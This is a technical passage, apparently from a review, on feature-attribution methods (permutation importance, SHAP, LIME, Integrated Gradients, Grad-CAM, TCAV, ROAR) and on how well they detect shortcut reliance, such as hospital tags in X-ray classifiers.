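Averaging over several baselines reduces the problem but does not remove it. If half the baseline images have the tag and none has an opacity, the tag's attribution is the average of 0.35 and 0, or 0.175. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. That advice favours (0, 0) here. The choice of baseline can matter even more in real data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee showed that an all-zero baseline and an average baseline can give most features attributions of opposite sign. An attribution is therefore hard to use as evidence if its baseline is not stated.

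### Permutation importance

The methods so far are local. Permutation importance is global, and Fisher and colleagues' "model reliance", the ratio of a model's error after shuffling a feature to its ordinary error, is one version of it. The statistician Leo Breiman's version of 2001 uses the difference instead, which Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, write as

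νⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ L(yₙ, f(xₙ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/N) Σₙ L(yₙ, f(xₙ)).

Here N is the number of examples, yₙ is the correct answer for example n, and L is the loss, a measure of error.

Suppose that half the X-rays in a large dataset have both the opacity and the tag and half have neither, that the toy model's score is exactly right for every image, and that L is the squared error. Shuffling the tags changes the tag on about half the images. On those images, the score moves by 0.4 if there is an opacity and by 0.3 if there isn't, so the importance of the tag is ½ × (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.0625. The same calculation for the opacity gives ½ × (0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.1025. These numbers are squared errors, so they can't be compared with the 0.45 and 0.35 above. They also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

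Permutation importance also depends on how much a feature varies. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected importance per example is twice its squared weight times its variance. If two tags have the same weight, one that appears on 1% of images gets about a twenty-fifth of the importance of one that appears on half of them.

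### Filling in missing features

Each X-ray in that dataset had either both a tag and an opacity or neither. Shuffling produced inputs with only one of the two, and the importance scores came entirely from those inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues mention shuffled tables that contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Models aren't trained on such inputs, so their outputs for them may be arbitrary.

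Shapley values raise the same problem, because most models can't run with a feature missing and the software has to fill in something. There are two main ways to define the score v(S). The marginal definition fills in the absent features from the baseline distribution without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional definition averages only over cases that match the known features:

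v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two agree if the features are independent of each other.

Marginal filling can make attributions depend on inputs that never occur. In the dataset where tag and opacity always go together, the toy model and a second model, h(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.8a, both give 0.1 to half the images and 0.9 to the other half. With the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values for opacity and tag are 0.45 and 0.35 in the toy model, but 0.8 and 0 in h. The models do differ, since a tag on a healthy patient's film would raise the toy model's score and leave h's unchanged, but this matters in practice only if such films can occur.

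Integrated Gradients goes further and uses inputs that are impossible by definition, such as an image with half a tag. If we replace ab in the toy model with max(0, 2a + b − 2), the scores for all four possible images stay the same, and so do the Shapley values. But Integrated Gradients gives about 0.467 and 0.333 instead of 0.45 and 0.35, because the new term differs from ab when a and b are between 0 and 1.

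Conditional filling avoids unrealistic inputs, but it is also how x₂ gets credit in the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ of Janzing and colleagues, where the two inputs are always equal. Suppose that each is 1 half the time, and take the input (1, 1):

1. With no features known, the expected output is ½.
2. If x₂ becomes known first, x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1. This gives x₂ a contribution of ½.
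3. If x₁ becomes known first, the output is already 1, and x₂ contributes nothing.
4. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average, 0.25, which is half of the 0.5 to be divided.

With marginal filling, the value used for x₁ does not depend on x₂. The Shapley value of x₂ is then 0, and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

Conditional filling can also hide a feature that the model uses. Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling in permutation importance so that the new examples resemble real ones. They convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, and convert back. They prove that the new examples follow the original distribution if the features have a particular kind of dependence, called a Gaussian copula. The resulting importance score measures only the information that a feature does not share with the others. When tag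 and opacity always go together, neither has any such information, and any shuffle that preserves the pairing leaves every image unchanged. Both features therefore get an importance of zero, even though one or both must determine the model's score.

Researchers disagree about which definition is better. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but used marginal filling as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling is the right definition, since it corresponds to changing some inputs and leaving the others alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to marginal filling because it tests the model on inputs it will never receive. Marginal filling is the better fit for checking reliance, for the reason Janzing and colleagues give. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the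 most common SHAP implementation also uses it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates the model around one input with a simpler model, usually a linear one. The software switches random sets of features off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits the linear model to the results. For images, it switches off whole patches by replacing them with the average of neighbouring pixels. The fit minimises

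Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z is an altered input, g is the linear model, π(z) gives more weight to inputs closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the attributions.

The toy model has only four possible inputs, so we can fit g to all of them and leave out the penalty. If all four inputs count equally, LIME gives 0.45 and 0.35. If each switched-off feature cuts an input's weight to a quarter, it gives 0.48 and 0.38. As the weight concentrates on the original image, the values approach the gradient's 0.5 and 0.4. What counts as "local" is thus a choice for the user, and it affects the answer. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting that makes the fit return exact Shapley values. For an input with k of d features present, it is

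π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The formula gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, which forces g to match the model exactly on both. They call this method Kernel SHAP.

When there are many features, LIME can't try every combination, so it has to sample them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. Two runs on the same prediction can give different attributions, so a tester should run LIME several times before relying on its ranking of the features.

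### Methods that work back through the network

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which, like layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output one layer at a time. It compares every unit in the network with that unit's value on a reference input. In its simplest rule, each unit's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines these multipliers across layers much as the chain rule combines gradients. Because it uses whole changes rather than slopes at a point, it can credit a feature even where the gradient is zero. Its attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on the reference.

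Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse photographs, divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i sends to unit j. If a unit with relevance 0.8 receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. The total stays the same at every layer, so the attributions sum to the output f(x). The rule becomes unstable when the amounts nearly cancel out, and a common variant adds a small number to the denominator. In networks built from the standard ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, and without constant terms, this variant is equivalent to multiplying each feature by its gradient.

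Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, take the following networks, with x₂ never negative:

- max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The two networks always give the same output. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The attributions differ only because the networks are wired differently. Integrated Gradients and SHAP do not have this problem because their attributions depend only on the function a network computes.

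*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name for convolutional networks, the type of image model that scans a picture for patterns. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a set of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where one pattern appears. If Aᵏ is the k-th map, with Z cells, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(i, j) and M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ(i, j)).

Each αₖ is the average effect of a map on the score, and M is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero. The software then enlarges M to cover the image, which produces a coarse heatmap. If the grid is 7 by 7, each cell covers about 2% of the X-ray, so the heatmap can't separate a small tag from whatever lies next to it. Grad-CAM is also not complete, and it doesn't show evidence against a diagnosis because it discards negative values. A later variant, HiResCAM, doesn't average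 the gradients, because averaging can highlight areas the model did not use.

### Access, cost and current use

McDermid and colleagues call a method model-agnostic if it works on any type of model and model-specific if it depends on the type. Model-agnostic methods only require running the model on chosen inputs, so they suit an outside auditor. Model-specific methods need the model's gradients or internal values.

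| Method | Scope | Access needed | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Global | Outputs and labelled data | The whole dataset, once per feature and shuffle |
| Gradient | Local | Gradients | 1, forward and backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Local | Gradients | 20–300, forward and backward |
| Kernel SHAP | Local | Outputs | Often thousands |
| LIME | Local | Outputs | 1 per altered input |
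| DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation | Local | Internals | 1, forward and backward |
| Grad-CAM | Local | Gradients and values of one layer | 1, forward and backward |

Most of these methods are about a decade old but are still standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, describes Kernel SHAP as the default for arbitrary models and Integrated Gradients as the most widely used method of its kind. For models made of decision trees, which are common with tabular data, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly by using the trees' structure. For transformers, the networks behind modern language models, the survey names attention rollout and a version of relevance propagation. Attention rollout combines the weights each layer gives to different parts of the input.

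Exact Shapley values for a model with d features require a score for each of the 2ᵈ sets of features. That is about a million scores for 20 features, so models with many more features need sampling. In experiments on small tables, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets of features and 100 baseline examples for SHAP, or about 50,000 combinations per explanation, compared with 20 steps for Integrated Gradients and 100 samples for LIME. Borgonovo and colleagues consider SHAP too computationally demanding for large-scale problems.

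The computation needed grows quickly for a large language model. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that such models read, Integrated Gradients still needs 20 to 300 passes. It has to work on the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, because a word has no gradient. Sampling Shapley values takes about 1,000 runs for a single random order of the tokens, and 100,000 runs for 100 orders. Those runs explain only one number, such as the probability of the next token, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens. Treating each of 20 sentences as one feature cuts the 100,000 runs to 2,000, but no longer gives a score for each word. Users who can reach a model only through a company's online service usually can't obtain gradients, so they have to use the methods that need the most runs.

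## How is an attribution turned into a test, and how is the attribution itself tested?

An attribution becomes a test once someone has said in advance which result would count as a failure. Otherwise a tester can dismiss a bright corner on an X-ray as noise, or switch to a method that produces a cleaner map. For a pneumonia model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. List the features the model should use, such as opacities in the lungs, and those it must not use, such as hospital tags, left-right markers and the image border.
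2. Fix the attribution method, its settings, the baseline and the test images.
3. Choose a statistic that turns each set of attributions into a number.
4. Set the value at which the model fails.
5. Run the test and report the results for each hospital, scanner and patient group as well as overall.

### Choosing a statistic and a threshold

A simple statistic is the share of attribution that falls on the set F of forbidden features:

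s = Σ_{i in F} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

The absolute values stop positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. In the toy model of the previous section, Integrated Gradients attributed 0.45 to the opacity and 0.35 to the tag when the baseline had neither, so the forbidden share is 0.35/0.8, or 44%. With a tagged baseline, the tag's attribution was zero, so the share is also zero. If the limit were 10%, the model would fail with the untagged baseline and pass with the tagged one, so the tester has to choose the baseline before the test.

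A test can also use ranks, for example by requiring that no forbidden feature is among the top five. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* divides each image into regions, ranks them by average attribution and combines the ranks over the whole dataset. It then compares the tested model's ranking with those of a balanced reference model and a model that predicts the sensitive attribute, such as sex. Fixed regions don't work well if the shortcut's position varies between images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead labels the meaningful parts of each image and adds up the attribution for each label, so the total for tags includes every tag, wherever it appears.

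The threshold is harder to justify, because a share of attribution cannot be converted into a probability of error. The tester can compare the tag's share of the attribution with its share of the image area. A tag that covers 2% of the image and gets 10% of the attribution has five times what an even spread would give it. A better method is to run the procedure on models known to rely on the tag and on models known to ignore it, and choose a threshold that separates the two groups.

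An average can hide a failure. Suppose the forbidden share is 1% on 95% of the images and 60% on the rest, which all come from one clinic. The average is just under 4%, so the model would pass a 5% limit while relying heavily on the shortcut at that clinic.

### Testing for a concept

Some properties have no location. An X-ray can be blurred without any single pixel carrying the blur. For such cases, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". The tester defines a concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped objects, and proceeds as follows:

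1. Run the examples and a set of random images through the network, and record the values inside one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction v, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, points towards "striped".
3. For each image x of a class, such as zebras, compute S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) stands for the layer's values and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for "zebra". S(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the layer's values move towards "striped".
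4. Report the fraction of the zebra images for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces some direction v. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This filter removed a result that made dots look important for recognising zebras.

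"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checks its method, TCAV, on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each picture had a word printed on it, and how often the word was correct varied between networks. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network depended on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely followed that accuracy. In a second test, 50 people saw heatmaps from two of the networks and judged how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

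A TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images on which a concept raises the class score, however slightly. A "hospital tag" concept that raises the pneumonia score by a thousandth on every image therefore gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. A concept that lowers the pneumonia score on every image gets 0, although the model is sensitive to it, and one that raises the score on half of the images and lowers it on the other half gets 0.5. In a safety test, TCAV can therefore support a claim that a model is sensitive to a concept, but not a claim that the model ignores it.

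### Penalising attribution on forbidden features

If a tester can measure attribution on a forbidden region, a developer can train the model to reduce it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added this penalty to the error that training minimises:

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)².

A_nd is 1 if feature d of example n is forbidden and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the model's gradient on forbidden features and does not depend on the gradient elsewhere.

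Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. With the penalty, test accuracy was about 96%, matching the same kind of network on digits without squares. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, doesn't work here because those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary error are about equally large.

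The penalty can clean up the map and leave the reliance in place, because it constrains the gradient only at the training examples. Take a version of the toy model in which b can vary between 0 (no tag) and 1 (a full tag):

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3(3b² − 2b³).

The gradient for the tag is 1.8b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and at b = 1. If every training image has either a full tag or none, the penalty is zero and a gradient map shows nothing on the tag, yet adding the tag raises the score by 0.3. Integrated Gradients would detect this effect, since it also uses the gradients at values of b between 0 and 1.

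In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in trained networks. They fitted a small network to points with two features and penalised its gradient with respect to the second. At every training point, the boundary between the classes ran parallel to the second feature's axis, as intended, but it curved overall, so the second feature still affected the output. Forcing the whole function to be smooth fixed this, though strong smoothing can also stop a model from learning the intended features.

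Heo and colleagues then combined the penalty with a more direct method. This method searches for the change to the forbidden region that most increases the error, and trains the model to withstand that change. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| Task | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Penalty and altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a decoy | 10.5% | 46.2% | 95.8% |
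| Diseased plant leaves | 54.8% | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 55.9% | 60.2% | 67.5% |

The digit task was harder than that of Ross and colleagues because the decoy filled half the image and could be on either side. In the skin data, about half the harmless lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and the cancers did not. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, which the heatmaps alone would not have shown.

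For the digit models, the choice of statistic also determines which model looks better. The typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 for the model trained with the penalty and 6.7 for one trained only to withstand altered inputs. But the penalty had shrunk the gradients everywhere, so relative to the gradient on the real digit, the figures were 0.26 and 0.05. The model trained with the penalty looks about 3,000 times better by the absolute gradient and five times worse by the relative one, yet the two models had almost the same accuracy on their worst groups.

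Later work has improved the penalty but has not settled whether it can be trusted. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient found as the forbidden region changes within set limits, instead of the gradient at the training example alone. This closes the gap in the toy example, provided the limits are wide enough. On plant leaves, one version reached 82% worst-group accuracy, compared with 65% for the original penalty. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that, in one of its synthetic settings, methods that removed the shortcut from linear models failed to remove it from neural networks. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which also trains models on their attributions, presents its results as agreement with human expectations, not as proof of what causes the predictions.

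If a developer has trained a model to produce attribution maps that don't highlight a forbidden feature, such maps are weak evidence that the model ignores that feature. The tester needs a different method, preferably an intervention test that changes the feature and records the output. A developer can also build a model to mislead an attribution audit, so it matters whether the auditor is independent and has enough access to check the result in other ways.

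### Randomising the weights

All of this assumes that the attributions are faithful to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed as a minimum requirement that a network's heatmaps should change when random numbers replace its learned weights. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original.

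Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. The maps from both methods hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation between the old and new attributions fell to about zero almost at once, but the maps stayed similar when the researchers ignored the signs, as is common in heatmaps. A viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

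In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. The Integrated Gradients maps for these networks still showed the outline of the digit. The researchers compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using a model. The filter's output can look like a convincing explanation because people expect a model to rely on an object's outline.

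*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the original test depends on the images as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The paper instead uses pictures of several objects, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks. They highlighted the object that determined the answer, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution with similar images, but it doesn't show that a method fails on all images. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, and the map can still be wrong.

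### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Deletion tests check whether the features with the highest attributions matter to the output. The tester removes features in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and plots the model's score after each step. A faithful ranking should make the score fall quickly. Insertion tests start from an empty image and add features in the same order, so a faithful ranking should make the score rise quickly. The area under the curve summarises either test. In the original toy model, removing the opacity first gives scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.47. Removing the tag first gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The lower average correctly favours the ranking that puts the opacity first.

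An image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

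They therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images, trains new networks from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. They applied it to 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each modified dataset, about 2,700 networks in all. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two methods related to SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

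ROAR has a bias of its own, so these results may be weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than they look. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. With half of each image removed, a retrained network scored 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered gaps remove little information. Neither choice of pixels used the model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

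Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring a map without using the model cannot add information about the model, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. But in 81 comparisons, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score 76 times and another 74 times. The figures were 78 and 76 for ROAD, a later version designed to reduce such problems. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect from smoothing its own maps. The effect may partly explain why two methods did best in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed scattered pixels.

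ROAR is also a poor test of reliance, because it tests a different model from the one that produced the attributions. If a map for the classifier that recognised horses by the tag in the corner of the photograph correctly highlights the tag, and ROAR removes it, the new network can learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy then barely falls, so the map scores badly even though it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until every redundant feature has been removed. For a safety test, it's better to keep the original model and make small, realistic changes, such as erasing the tag, than to delete half the image or retrain.

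### Models with a planted answer

The tests so far can't compare an attribution with a known answer, because nobody knows what the model really uses. Researchers can get round this by training models to rely on a feature they choose, as Kim and colleagues did with captions. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then used an intervention test to establish whether each model relied on the signal, adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and recording how often the answer switched to the class with the planted signal. They counted a model as relying on the signal if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

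A planted answer lets a tester estimate the rates of misses and false alarms, both of which are needed to choose a threshold. The 2022 study found both kinds of error. Attribution methods could show a visible tag when the tester knew to look for it, but they were less effective for blur, and they sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use. People who did not know about the signal in advance did badly with every method tested.

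Even on simple data, an attribution method can miss features that a model uses. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the model used them. Gradients identified them, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. *GridVQA-X* (2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions about pictures. It trains one model to use the spatial relations in the picture and another to exploit planted statistical cues instead, so a good explanation method should distinguish the two.

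These tests are limited because researchers plant shortcuts that are easy to describe. A method that finds a printed tag may still miss a subtle difference between scanners. The 2022 study's two groups also leave out models that switch their answer between 10% and 85% of the time, even though any hospital would worry about a model that switches its answer because of a hospital tag for half of its patients.

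### Agreement with radiologists

Medical researchers often check heatmaps against outlines drawn by radiologists. A common measure is "intersection over union", the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven attribution methods with human experts. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Coarse maps are at a disadvantage on small findings, because a map whose smallest possible patch covers 2% of the image can't score above 0.25 on a nodule that covers 0.5%.

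A poor match may mean that the model relies on the wrong part of the input, or that it relies on the right part but the attribution map is inaccurate. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, though the remedy is a new model in the first case and a new attribution method in the second.

A good match shows that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful. A program that always highlighted the middle of the lungs would overlap with many radiologists' outlines without using the model. *CAMAL* (2026) makes the same distinction for methods that train a model's heatmaps to match outlines of the relevant objects, since the highlighted region can match the outline without influencing the decision. Localisation scores are useful if a doctor will use the map to find the disease, but as evidence of reliance they need support from a test that changes the image.

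### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different answers. To measure how much two methods disagree, researchers commonly count the features that appear in both methods' top k. Some count a feature only if both methods also give it the same sign or the same rank. The overlap needs to be compared with chance, because two random rankings of 20 features share a quarter of their top five on average.

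Practitioners have no settled way to resolve such conflicts. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which 86% of participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. *AGREE* proposes combining the rankings and giving more weight to methods that agree with the others.

Combining the rankings from several attribution methods can hide a result that matters for safety. Suppose four methods give the hospital tag no importance and one ranks it first. The four may share a baseline that already contains the tag, in which case the fifth is correct and a weighted vote would give the wrong answer. Agreement between related methods, such as gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones. A cautious tester would report the results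 of every method chosen in advance and, if any of them flags a forbidden feature, erase that feature and run the model again.

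## Do explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag can check whether the attribution falls on the tag. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. Attribution did reveal the unsuspected tag on the horse photographs, but experiments with planted shortcuts give a better idea of how often explanations would alert someone who doesn't know what to look for.

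### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a signal (a tag, stripes or blur) in one class of images in each of three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis on knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For example, they put an "MGH" hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

They expressed the result of their intervention test, the rate at which adding the signal switches a model's answer, as a "spurious score". For a signal s planted in class j, the score is

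P[f(x with s added) = j | f(x) ≠ j].

A "spurious" model scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and a "normal" model scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They then computed attribution maps with four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. To compare two maps, they used a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

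- **Known signal.** How closely does a spurious model's map of a tagged image match an ideal map that highlights only the tag? A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** How similar are the maps that a spurious and a normal model give for an image without the tag? A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the tester.
- **False alarm.** How similar are the two models' maps for a tagged image? A high value is bad, because the tester might wrongly accuse the normal model. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

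The table gives the range over the four methods for the tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag for spurious models, but also for normal models that ignore it. On the dog photographs, the normal models' gradient maps matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better (0.76) than the spurious models' maps did (0.71). Guided backpropagation scored highest in every comparison, including those where a high score is bad. Blur was hard to detect even for a tester who knew about it, with known-signal values of only 0.13 to 0.35.

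Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a tester to an unknown tag. The numbers support this most clearly for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the unknown-signal values were about 0.3 to 0.4, so the two models' maps differed. It's unclear how a tester could use that difference, since testers usually have no normal model for comparison, and none of the measures shows how much the maps of two normal models differ.

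The unknown-signal comparison is also a hard case because it uses only images without the signal. An auditor's images often come from the same source as the training data and include some that contain the shortcut, as about a fifth of the horse photographs did.

The study also covered TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the tester supplies. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did poorly on blur. It raised no false alarms. When the researchers supplied only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

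*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reports more favourable results from a related experiment. Sun and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and planted a tag, bright vertical lines or an obstruction in some of the positive images. They then measured how much of the planted signal fell within the top 10% of attributed pixels. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the lines. Attri-Net, a model designed to produce its own attribution maps, gave the most balanced results. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the signal. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing model. However, they scored the maps only on images where the planted signal changed the prediction, and computing the score requires knowing where the signal is. The results are therefore better evidence that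 attribution maps can confirm a suspected shortcut than that they can reveal an unsuspected one.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that recognise dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or, in the control group, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

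| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who knew nothing about the shortcuts did not conclusively reject the spurious models with any of the explanation methods. Among those who knew, only the TCAV group rejected them. The explanations lowered the uninformed participants' median rating of spurious models from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a safety review needs someone to object. The training images also lowered the rating of normal models to 3, so they did not help people tell normal models from spurious ones.

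Participants may do better when the question is more specific. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, made pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and the shape of the animals' blocks correlate with the kind of animal, then changed one attribute at a time to confirm that the model used both. They asked 240 people whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model, and kept 192 responses after exclusions.

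One group saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the model's score and answered 80.8% of the questions correctly. A second group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step until the model's answer changed, and scored 84.5%, which was not significantly better. A third group saw concepts that software had extracted from the model and scored about 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The counterfactuals helped people notice the subtle colour bias, which 82% of that group identified, compared with 59% of the grid group. But the counterfactuals also changed the background slightly, and 21% of the people who saw them wrongly called the background relevant, compared with 4% of the grid group.

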